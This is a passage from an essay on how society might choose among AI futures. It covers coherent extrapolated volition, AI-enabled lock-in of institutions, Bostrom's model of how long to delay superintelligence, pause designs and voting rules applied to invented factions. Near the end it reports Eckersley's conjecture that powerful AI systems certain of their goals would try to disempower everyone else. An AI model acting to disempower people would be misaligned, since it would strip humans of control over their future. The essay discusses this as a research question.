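One reader of the essay replied that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where they want society to go, so hoping for a useful consensus is itself utopian. Another suggested that a society should always remain a viatopia, because an end state that seemed excellent to its members might still be narrow and bad.

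### Giving the reflection to a machine

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should do the reflecting on humanity's behalf. The idea, often shortened to CEV, is the best-known plan for acting on extrapolated preferences. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later version, which works roughly like this:

1. The AI predicts what each living person would want if they knew everything it knows.
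2. It also supposes that they could think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly and have better self-control.
3. It looks for wishes that most of these improved people would share.
4. It acts on the shared wishes.

LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky's original wording, which adds the condition that people had "grown up farther together". This could reduce conflicts of value, because people who had shared more of their lives might want more of the same things. But someone would have to judge which shared history to imagine.

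Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), human decision-makers would have to make the AI follow the procedure and then let it work, without choosing the final outcome themselves. Arbital recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes a warning that writing such a program with ordinary programming skills would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". It also reports that Yudkowsky considered his essay on CEV obsolete almost as soon as it appeared, because he had confused CEV as a starting procedure with CEV as a pleasant place to live.

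The proposal does not specify how far to improve people before asking them, how many of them must agree, or what to do where they disagree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want the AI not to turn them into paperclips but disagree about other things. The Hurried, the Cautious and the Excluded could also agree on some things and disagree on others. Only existing humans count, so animals and future people depend on what existing humans would want for them. CEV also could not help the society choose between Race and Treaty, because that choice would be over by the time the necessary AI existed.

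### Whether anything can last that long

There is more reason to wait if institutions could make a bad choice last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that it would be feasible to use AI to make some institutions last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume AI systems that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They say little about how likely anyone is to build such institutions.

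An institution would first have to preserve its goals without distortion. A written constitution leaves new cases open, and the people who wrote it eventually die. An AI system trained on those goals could keep answering questions about new cases, and its owners could keep many copies. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, a majority of three copies would be corrupted about 1 time in 3,400, and a majority of five about 1 time in 100,000.

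The institution would then need agents that stayed loyal to its goals. If learning gradually changed an AI's values, the institution could restart an unchanged copy for important decisions, or let systems with different experiences vote. A very cautious institution could forbid lines of thought that might change its values, even if this stopped progress in philosophy.

Finally, it would have to survive attack. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution which already dominated the world could do this with loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. They explain why past governments fell and why those causes might disappear:

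- Foreign powers defeated many governments. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. A world government would have no foreign enemies.
- Leaders died and their successors wanted something else. AI systems need not die. This cause may matter less than it seems, since one analysis found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.
- New technology favoured new values or helped them spread. A group that was already dominant could prevent others from using it to gain an advantage.
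- Soldiers and officials joined coups or allowed them to succeed. AI systems could replace those people.

The second step is the weakest, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue chosen goals, and Finnveden and colleagues cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating. Earlier arguments were less rigorous. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, the author admits that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and relied on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with two others.

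If they are right, a mistake could be permanent, which strengthens the case for waiting. But a group unwilling to wait could make its own choice permanent while everyone else reflects, so any arrangement for postponing the choice must itself be somewhat stable. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

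### Whether reflection brings agreement

Many people hope that enough time and good advice would lead humanity to similar values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine a demanding form of this hope, in which most people with power come to understand what is truly good and want to bring it about. They were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed it. Some thought that even a world dictator would have a good chance of finding and pursuing the best future.

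Optimists can point out that nearly everyone already values health, wealth and freedom, and that many moral disputes are really disputes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that health and wealth are useful for almost any aim, so agreement about them is little evidence that people share final aims. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants might both want better medicine today. With enough technology, the first might choose a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left in it, which the second would consider a poor life. People can likewise agree on viatopia's primary goods without agreeing on how to use them, which limits what viatopia can settle.

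Some present agreement may also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation against it after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set out from one spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

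Optimists also point to moral progress. Slavery has lost its defenders, and the World Values Survey shows a general shift towards secular values and self-expression as countries grow richer. But people shaped by modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. The trend may also depend on conditions that AI could end, such as an economy that needs educated workers. Many victims of past injustice won their rights partly by protesting, and the roughly 200 million chickens slaughtered every day cannot do that.

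Superintelligent advisers could make reflection much better by correcting factual mistakes and pointing out arguments that no human has considered. Even the greatest human philosophers may be barely able to do the job, as Bostrom suggested when he compared them to dogs walking on their hind legs. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advice to help, but they doubt that people will follow it wherever it leads. Politicians, for example, choose advisers who share their outlook. A man might buy his partner a birthday present even if he suspects that, after long ethical reflection, he would give the money to strangers instead.

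Wealth might make people more generous, because the very rich soon run out of useful things to buy. The evidence for this is weak so far. The world's billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that income. Patient altruists might also come to own a larger share of the world's wealth because they save more. But people can be patient for selfish or mistaken reasons, and the important decisions may come before savings have had time to grow.

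The main argument against convergence applies whether or not moral facts exist. If they do, most people might find the truth strange and demanding, and could learn it without wanting to act on it. If believing a moral truth always motivates people, some will avoid learning truths that would require too much of them. If there are no moral facts independent of what people want, people with different starting points have no shared truth to converge on, and each can choose their own way of reflecting. They may weigh intuitions against simple theories differently, or disagree about how far to let reflection change their views.

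MacAskill and Moorhouse add that broad agreement would not be enough, because they think only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value that is possible. Two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are most pleasant and which kinds of mind produce them best. If two people have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they have a 12 percent chance of agreeing on all of them.

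An optimist can reject the premise that the target is narrow. If many different futures would be nearly as good as the best, rough agreement is enough. Reflection can also help without complete convergence, because much of the conflict between the Hurried and the Cautious is about how dangerous AI is, which time may settle even if their values still differ. Groups whose values never converge might still trade with one another, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the most likely route to a very good future. After working through these arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from below 1 percent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 percent.

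### The price of a year

Delaying superintelligence could mean that people die whom it would have saved. Bostrom cites a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of a world population of 8.3 billion. Suppose that safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, and that a failed launch would kill everyone. For people now alive, a year's delay then saves lives on balance only if it reduces the risk of failure by at least about 0.75 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only half of the deaths, half that reduction would be enough.

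Bostrom's model finds the launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life. If safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate r, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the present risk, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ is the rate after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is less than 1, the best policy is to launch at once. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, to match remaining life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years. With these values, the formula gives the following delays:

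| Yearly fall in risk | Present risk 5% | Present risk 20% | Present risk 50% | Present risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Bostrom finds that the best delay is much longer in some cases when later years of life are discounted by 3 percent annually. If the present risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, this discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29 years.

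The result also depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom's rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, is more than three times the share of people who now die each year, because most people alive are young enough to have decades left. The model therefore overstates how many people would die in the first years of a delay. If the risk is 20 percent now and falls by a tenth each year, then at a death rate of 0.75 percent, waiting another year saves lives until the risk reaches about 7 percent, which takes ten years. The actual wait would be somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be several years instead of the eight months that Bostrom's rate gives.

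People who count future generations accept far longer delays. Curran cites an estimate of 100 trillion future people. If that estimate is right, reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would save a billion expected lives, about as many as are lost in 16 years at the present death rate. A reduction of one percentage point would save as many as are lost in about 16,000 years. This calculation counts a life that never begins as a loss equal to a death, which many people reject, and leaves out any other danger that might destroy civilisation during the delay.

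### When to pause

A year of waiting may improve safety more after AGI exists than before, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. Bostrom therefore assumes that research reduces the risk at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 or 10 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. On these assumptions, research removes nearly half of the remaining risk in the first 16 months. Over the next five years, at the 5 percent rate, it removes less than a quarter of what is left.

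This explains why a short, late pause so often comes out best in his models. If AGI is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until then, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months for a present risk of 20 percent, and 1.3 years for 50 percent. But these rates are assumptions that nobody has measured. If the early progress failed to appear, hurrying towards AGI and pausing only at the end would have left less time for research beforehand.

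A good policy would also respond to evidence, because testing doesn't help a government or company that would launch whatever the results. In another version of the model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with an 80 percent risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1 percent of the time. One with a 20 percent risk would pass about half the time, and one with a 10 percent risk nearly three-quarters of the time, so the tests reliably identify very dangerous systems but do little to distinguish between fairly dangerous ones. In one scenario, Bostrom finds that testing delays the average launch from 1.3 years after AGI arrives to 3.2 years, and reduces the risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk.

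Real pauses can also fail. Bostrom warns that an early pause may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it would help. Development may move to less careful countries or, if a ban exempts national security, into military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, ending it may bring a sudden and dangerous jump in AI capabilities. A temporary pause may also become permanent if people keep extending it because they never feel ready to accept the risk.

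### Who loses by waiting

Waiting favours some people over others. The old and the sick have the least time to wait. Bostrom adds that the poor should also generally want an early launch, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong. He finds it plausible that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger. A society that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore launch sooner. Family ties complicate this, because a grandmother may accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, and they may want an earlier launch for her sake.

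A critic in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper objected that it leaves out futures worse than death. If a powerful few controlled the first superintelligent systems, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The poor would then have a great deal to lose from an early launch. For the Excluded, the value of waiting depends on whether people use the time to share control or only to make the machines safer for those who already control them.

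Better medicine would reduce what everyone loses by waiting. One commenter preferred cryonics to a rush for superintelligence. Cryonics preserves bodies at very low temperatures for later revival. Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics or, better still, in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. In the paper, he imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of dying than they would now face in ten. Letting narrower AI systems speed up medical research during a pause would be one way to compensate the Hurried for the delay.

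### Expiry dates and stages

Some pauses end by themselves. A developer with a lead over its competitors can pause to work on safety until one of them catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new authority that might remain after it is no longer needed, but present leads are only a few months. Two rival powers could instead suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

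A law or treaty can have an expiry date too, but its effect depends on who decides what happens next. Suppose the three groups adopt Treaty for ten years and then vote on whether to switch to Race. If their preferences have not changed, the Hurried and the Excluded will outvote the Cautious two to one. The Cautious might therefore reject the expiry date, unless they expect the evidence to change minds or the rules require a supermajority for an irreversible step. If all three groups must agree, the outcome depends on the default. The Cautious can keep Treaty forever if it continues until everyone agrees to end it, but the Hurried can end it alone if it lapses unless everyone agrees to renew it.

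A society can limit the power of the default by ending the pause once systems pass a safety test, and by setting a final date in case the test proves useless. Bostrom thinks such a rule might be better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts that regulators could specify sensible criteria precisely enough. Still, the groups would be arguing about evidence, and they could agree on the test before they knew which systems would pass.

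The society could decide in stages, allowing medical uses first, then wider economic use, and leaving until last the steps that would be hardest to reverse, such as giving AI systems control of armed forces or adopting a permanent world constitution. The Hurried would get some of the benefits early, and the Cautious would keep a chance to stop. However, each stage can make the next harder to refuse, because companies and governments that have come to depend on AI will resist turning it off. Finnveden and colleagues expect that an institution could become more stable gradually, with no sharp moment when its values become locked in. A rule that reserves only the final, formal step for a later vote might therefore take effect after the outcome is already fixed.

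## Voting on and scoring the remaining options

When a society can no longer delay a choice, it needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice or ranking. In the invented example, Race, Treaty and Joint project remain, and majority voting produces a cycle. Other rules produce a winner, but which option wins depends on the rule.

### Arrow's theorem

Around 1950 Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student in economics, asked whether any procedure could turn people's rankings into a sensible ranking for the whole society. Earlier writers had studied voting rules one at a time. Arrow instead listed conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in what is now their standard form:

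- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always gives an ordering from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become society's preferences, whatever everyone else wants.
- Society's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

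Arrow proved that with more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting between pairs meets all but the second, because it can produce a cycle.

Arrow's theorem shows less than the political scientist William Riker thought when he concluded from it that government by the will of the people is an illusion. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority voting works well. It shows that some combination of preferences would make a rule fail, not that the preferences a society actually has will do so. If the number of voters is odd and deliberation makes their preferences single-peaked, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. Arrow also allowed rules to use only rankings, so the theorem doesn't settle what a society could do with information about how strongly people feel.

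Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that a similar theorem covers rules that choose a single winner, so dropping the demand for a full ranking does not help. Weakening the ordering condition so that society's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be helps only a little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules this adds give a veto to each member of some group. If all three groups in the example had a veto, society would prefer Treaty to Patchwork slowdown and treat every other pair as tied, which adds nothing to the result of the dominance test.

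### How a rejected option can change the winner

Most practical voting rules give up independence. The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. With all four trajectories on the ballot, the points are:

| | Hurried | Cautious | Excluded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
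| Treaty | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Joint project | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Patchwork slowdown | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Treaty wins with all four options on the ballot. If the society first strikes out Patchwork slowdown because Treaty dominates it, the other three options tie with 3 points each, even though nobody has changed their mind about them. Treaty won the first count only because all three groups rank it above Patchwork slowdown, while Race and Joint project each rank above Patchwork slowdown in only two groups.

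Strictly speaking, Arrow's condition keeps the options fixed and changes people's preferences, rather than removing an option, although Arrow himself illustrated it with a candidate who dies after the poll. The Borda count fails this test too. If the Hurried came to prefer Joint project to Patchwork slowdown, Joint project would rise to 6 points and tie with Treaty, even though every group would still rank Treaty and Joint project in the same order.

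This is not always a fault, because when the Hurried rank Joint project below even Patchwork slowdown, they reveal something about how much they dislike Joint project. The political theorist Gerry Mackie makes a similar point about the 2000 American presidential election, in which George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader all ran. Arrow's condition forbids using voters' opinions of Nader to compare Gore with Bush, even though Nader was clearly relevant.

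Someone can manipulate the result by adding options. Suppose the society has dropped Patchwork slowdown, and the Excluded then propose two versions of Joint project, one based in Geneva and one in Singapore, with every group slightly preferring Geneva. The Geneva version now gets 6 points, Treaty 5 and Race 4. The Hurried could make Race win in the same way by proposing two versions of it. Under other rules, near-copies hurt the option they copy. Conitzer and colleagues imagine diners of whom 52 percent prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, its supporters split 26 to 26, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48 percent of first choices.

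The choice of voting rule can matter as much as the list of options. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three candidates in which three respected rules (the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs) each elect a different winner from the same ballots. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, and ranked pairs breaks a cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority. Neither would pick a winner here, because the three groups are the same size, so each option has the same number of first places and every majority in the cycle is two to one.

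### Voting strategically

So far every group has voted honestly. Suppose the society votes first between Race and Treaty, and then between the winner and Joint project. If everyone votes honestly, Joint project wins, which is the option the Hurried like least of the three. The Hurried can do better by voting for Treaty over Race, their favourite, in the first round. Treaty then wins both votes, and the Hurried score it at 60, compared with 40 for Joint project.

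Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that under any ordinary voting rule, somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. The result covers every rule that always picks one winner from people's rankings, lets at least three options win, and doesn't let one person dictate the result. The theorem does not show how often voters can gain this way. It is harder when they know little about one another's preferences, but large blocs that have argued in public for years will know a great deal.

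Strategic voting can also leave everyone worse off. In a Borda count with all four options, each group might keep its favourite in first place and move Patchwork slowdown up to second to push its rivals down. If all three groups did this, Patchwork slowdown would win with 6 points to 4 each for Race, Treaty and Joint project, although every group prefers Treaty to it. Borda is said to have told critics who complained that voters could manipulate his method that he meant it for honest people.

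### Using the strength of preferences

Rankings leave out something that seems important. The Hurried prefer Treaty to Joint project by 20 points, while the Cautious prefer Treaty to Race by 60. Three well-known rules use such differences, or the scores themselves, and each selects a different trajectory:

| | Sum of scores | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 170 | 10 | 60 |
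| Treaty | 165 | 35 | 40 |
| Joint project | 160 | 40 | 60 |

Choosing the option with the largest total score gives Race, even though the Cautious score just 10 under it, because the Hurried gain so much. The justification for this rule is that a gain of ten points matters equally whoever receives it. Classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham held this view, and Harsanyi was its most rigorous modern defender. Robert Nozick objected with the "utility monster", a being that gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else that the total is largest when everyone else gives it everything. A designer might be able to build a digital mind like that.

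Leximin picks the option that is best for the worst-off, and breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off, and so on. It selects Joint project, whose lowest score is 40. Its defenders appeal to Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged, and to Sen, who proposed the tie-breaking version. Defenders think the people who do worst have the strongest complaint, and that other people's larger gains don't answer it. Harsanyi replied with a case in which two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. A rule that always favours the worse-off gives the drug to the dying patient. It also ranks scores of 11, 12 and 12 above scores of 10, 95 and 95.

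Under the rule of smallest maximum regret, the winner is the option that makes the largest regret of any group as small as possible. A group's regret is the difference between its score for its favourite option and its score for the option chosen. The Hurried lose 40 points under Treaty and the Excluded lose 35, while the Cautious lose 60 under Race and the Hurried lose 60 under Joint project, so Treaty wins. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the rule for decisions under uncertainty, and also suggested it for groups whose members hold different beliefs. It appeals to people who want a compromise in which no party makes an enormous sacrifice.

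The weakness of minimizing the largest regret is that an absurd proposal can change the result even when it cannot win, so a group can gain by making one. Suppose someone suggests handing every frontier laboratory to the Excluded, who score this at 100, while the Hurried score it at 20 and the Cautious at 5. The proposal has a largest regret of 80, so it loses. But the Excluded now give up 65 points under Treaty, which puts it behind Race and Joint project, whose largest regrets are still 60.

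### The scale problem

All three rules assume that a point means the same for every group, but the usual way of constructing scores does not support this. Suppose the Cautious are indifferent between Joint project for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of Treaty and a one-third chance of Race. Joint project must then lie two-thirds of the way from Race to Treaty on their scale, which is why it scores 50 when Race scores 10 and Treaty 70. Scores of 20 for Race, 100 for Joint project and 140 for Treaty would fit the gamble just as well. The gamble fixes the relative spacing of the options, but not the size of a point or where zero lies.

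If the Cautious report the doubled scores, the sums become 180 for Race, 235 for Treaty and 210 for Joint project. Treaty now wins, although the Cautious would make exactly the same choices as before. The other two rules have the same problem:

| Change to the scores | Largest sum | Leximin | Smallest maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Race | Joint project | Treaty |
| Double the Cautious group's | Treaty | Joint project | Treaty |
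| Double the Excluded group's | Race and Joint project tie | Treaty | Race and Joint project tie |
| Double the Hurried group's | Race | Joint project | Race |
| Add 50 to each of the Cautious group's | Race | Race | Treaty |

Adding 50 to each of the Cautious group's scores cannot affect the ranking by sum or anyone's regret, because it raises every option equally. But it changes who counts as worst-off, so it can change the result of leximin. All three methods require interpersonal comparisons, since a society has to judge whether one group is worse off than another to use leximin, and whether one group gains more than another loses to use the sum or regret.

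Arrow thought it made no sense to compare the strength of different people's preferences, so he allowed only rankings. Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless people's scales are also comparable. A common fix is to score the options for each group from 0 for its worst to 100 for its best. For the three surviving trajectories, the scores add up to about 171 for Race, 167 for Joint project and 133 for Treaty. But this method assumes that every group has the same amount at stake, which is one of the things the groups disagree about. If Race threatened the Cautious with death and Treaty only inconvenienced the Hurried, equal ranges would hide that difference.

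Another response is to replace numbers with grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible", and rank options by their median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, because grades contain more information than a ranking. Late in life, Arrow accepted that his framework had left this possibility out. The rule still requires people to mean the same thing by each grade. If one group uses "terrible" for what another calls "mildly disappointing", an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies.

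Medians limit the effect of exaggeration when people are choosing a single number. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks an AI's answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If she reports 0, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to her own view, but the median stays at 6. A median would therefore suit an assembly that had to set a maximum acceptable risk. If the Hurried proposed 10 percent, the Excluded 2 percent and the Cautious 0.1 percent, the median would be 2 percent, and it would stay there if the Hurried proposed a higher number or the Cautious a lower one. Exaggeration can still change the result when the assembly scores several options and picks the one with the highest median. In the example, Race and Treaty both have a median score of 60, and the Hurried can make Race win by scoring Treaty at 0.

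### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem gives adding up weighted scores a stronger argument than any of its rivals has. Besides rational preferences for each person and for the group's decision-maker, and respect for unanimous preferences, the theorem needs two further premises. The group must be indifferent whenever everyone in it is indifferent, and everyone, including the decision-maker, must assign the same probabilities to what might happen. The example shows why the group must then rank prospects by a weighted sum. Toss a fair coin between Treaty and Joint project, and the expected scores are 50 for the Hurried, 60 for the Cautious and 52.5 for the Excluded. Now imagine a new option, X, that gives them exactly these scores for certain. Everybody is indifferent between X and the coin toss, so the group must be indifferent as well. But a group that follows the axioms values an even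 gamble at the midpoint of its two outcomes. Writing V for the group's valuation,

V(X) = ½V(Treaty) + ½V(Joint project).

So whenever X's scores are the average of two other options' scores, its value to the group must also be the average of theirs. A weighted sum meets this requirement. With equal weights, X is worth 162.5, halfway between 165 and 160. Leximin fails it because X's lowest score is 50, while the lowest scores for Treaty and Joint project are 35 and 40. Leximin therefore ranks X above both, when X should lie between them.

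Critics have attacked each premise. People with incomplete preferences do not satisfy the axioms, and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) makes the related point that any weighted sum presupposes that every pair of options is comparable. The groups in the example disagree about how dangerous AI is, so the premise of shared probabilities fails for them. Without shared probabilities, everyone might favour a gamble only because each side expects to win. Sen objected that numbers constructed to represent people's choices among gambles need not measure their welfare, so the sum of those numbers may not measure total welfare.

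The theorem does not solve the scale problem either. If the Cautious double their scores and the society halves their weight, every sum stays the same. So "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone decides how large a point is for each group.

### Lotteries

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised the best-known objection to holding a group's preferences to the axioms of rational choice. Suppose a society has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. Most people think tossing a coin is fairer than just giving the good to one of them, but Harsanyi's theorem implies that the coin toss is no better, because total welfare is the same whoever gets the good.

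In the example, a coin toss between Treaty and Joint project gives every group an expected score of at least 50, whereas Treaty alone leaves the Excluded at 35 and Joint project alone leaves the Hurried at 40. Before the toss, the lottery is fairer than either option alone. After it, either the Excluded still end up with 35 or the Hurried still end up with 40. The losers had an equal chance, but that may be little consolation to their grandchildren, who live with the result. The lottery would also lose a vote against Race, because the Hurried and the Excluded both prefer Race.

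*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) recommends considering a more systematic approach, the maximal lottery, when majorities cycle. It assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in majority votes. If one option beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. With three equal groups in a cycle, Race, Treaty and Joint project each get one-third, just as the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time, and Patchwork slowdown gets zero. The expected scores are about 67 for the Hurried, 43 for the Cautious and 55 for the Excluded.

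A random draw breaks the cycle without favouring any option arbitrarily, but it gives a one-in-three chance of Race, which the Cautious regard as close to the worst possible outcome. A society can keep such options out of the draw by setting minimum conditions first. The losing side would still have strong reason to demand a second draw, and it might refuse to accept the first if the outcome were permanent.

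### What writers on AI have drawn from social choice

Many AI developers already use a version of the Borda count, mostly without having chosen it. To train a language model on human feedback, they ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit a "reward model" that gives each answer one score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that, with complete data and no limits on the form of the reward model, the scores rank answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, which is the Borda ranking. This ranking tends to favor answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the scores, and near-copies are common because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways.

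Real reward models can do worse, ranking answer B above answer A even when every person prefers A, because one formula has to score every possible answer. Comparisons also don't show how much people care. If half of a population prefers each answer, the data look the same whether everybody is nearly indifferent or both sides feel strongly. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, collecting two comparisons from each person instead of one is enough to recover the missing information. A survey about trajectories should therefore ask each person several linked questions, including some about gambles.

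Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose an aggregation rule openly. For example, they propose having a jury rank the answers to each prompt, then combining the rankings by a stated rule before training begins. They also think social choice theory can help people decide which AI systems to build, a decision closer to choosing among long-run AI futures.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat a finished AI system as a voting rule. The system f receives a request X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of n stakeholders, and produces an output

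Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ).

In their example, a chatbot advises school students on university courses, and the stakeholders are education authorities, parents' associations and the universities themselves. Researchers could test whether such a system meets conditions like Arrow's. For instance, it should not give an answer when every stakeholder prefers another available one, and no stakeholder should get a worse result by stating a preference than by staying silent. Since AI systems are complex and partly random, the researchers suggest counting violations over many requests instead of requiring that there be none. Equal treatment alone is a poor test, because a system that ignored everybody would pass it.

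In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley is less worried about Arrow's impossibility theorem than about those in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures in which different numbers of people exist. He thinks AI systems may escape Arrow's theorem because they might be able to compare people's preferences and need not guard against strategic voting, but the population ethics theorems would still apply.

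These theorems matter when trajectories lead to populations of different sizes. Adding up welfare implies that a trillion people with lives worth 1 point each are better than ten billion with lives worth 90 each, since the totals are 1,000 billion and 900 billion points. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Averaging welfare avoids it but can favour adding tortured people over adding a larger number of people with good lives, which is no better. If 1,000 people have 90 points each, adding 1,000 people at 80 lowers the average to 85, while adding ten tortured people at minus 100 lowers it only to about 88. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six such unpleasant implications.

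Eckersley concludes that a system making high-stakes decisions should be uncertain about its goals, and he calculates a minimum for that uncertainty. Suppose that strong intuitions support ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. Any consistent ranking violates at least one of these intuitions. The probabilities of violating each one must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of those probabilities is a third or more. With a cycle of k steps, the minimum is 1/k. An uncertain system could act when one option was clearly more likely to be best, and otherwise ask for human supervision, look for a better option or choose at random. Eckersley conjectures that powerful systems that are certain about their open-ended goals would nearly always try to disempower everyone else, while uncertain ones would usually tolerate other agents.

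This advice is less useful to people than to machines, because a machine can pass a hard choice to its supervisors and a society cannot. Doing nothing also has drawbacks. The constraints that Eckersley hopes AI can avoid apply fully to governments, which cannot directly observe what other governments want and have reasons to misreport what they want themselves. Wang describes a more modest division of labour. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for distributing donated livers in the United States, identified those that no other rule beat on every measure, such as total deaths and regional inequality, and left policymakers to choose among them.

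### From a chatbot to a civilisation

Some lessons from models also apply to trajectories. Near-identical options, exaggerated scores and strategic votes can distort either kind of decision, and an openly stated rule is easier to criticise than one hidden in a training process.

Other parts of the theory depend on repeated decisions. A chatbot answers millions of questions, so a group that dislikes one answer may like the next. Bachmann and colleagues discuss fairness over time, which means that a group making up 20 percent of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least 20 percent of the decisions. A lottery over answers works similarly, since every view appears about as often as it should over many conversations. But a civilisation draws its future only once, so if Race comes up, the Cautious cannot expect Treaty next time. Proportional influence would become possible again only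 if the chosen trajectory left many later decisions open.

Developers can also test a model repeatedly before release, count its violations and retrain it if it fails, but nobody can test a trajectory this way. People who compare chatbot answers usually have little to gain by lying, while a government choosing between Race and Treaty may believe that its survival depends on the result. Those people also read finished answers, whereas "Joint project" is a label for institutions that do not yet exist, so each group may be scoring a different idea of it.

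Bachmann and colleagues present their approach as complementary to research on institutions and governance, and do not claim that it settles such matters. One decision they discuss, whether anyone should build a given system at all, resembles a choice of trajectory. For this decision, they suggest that stakeholders agree beforehand on the tests a system must pass. Stakeholders would choose a small set of tests by a rule that represents different groups, and set the thresholds by a median. They also hold that a democratic process, such as a council with expert advisers, should decide how much weight each group gets.

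### Choosing the rule

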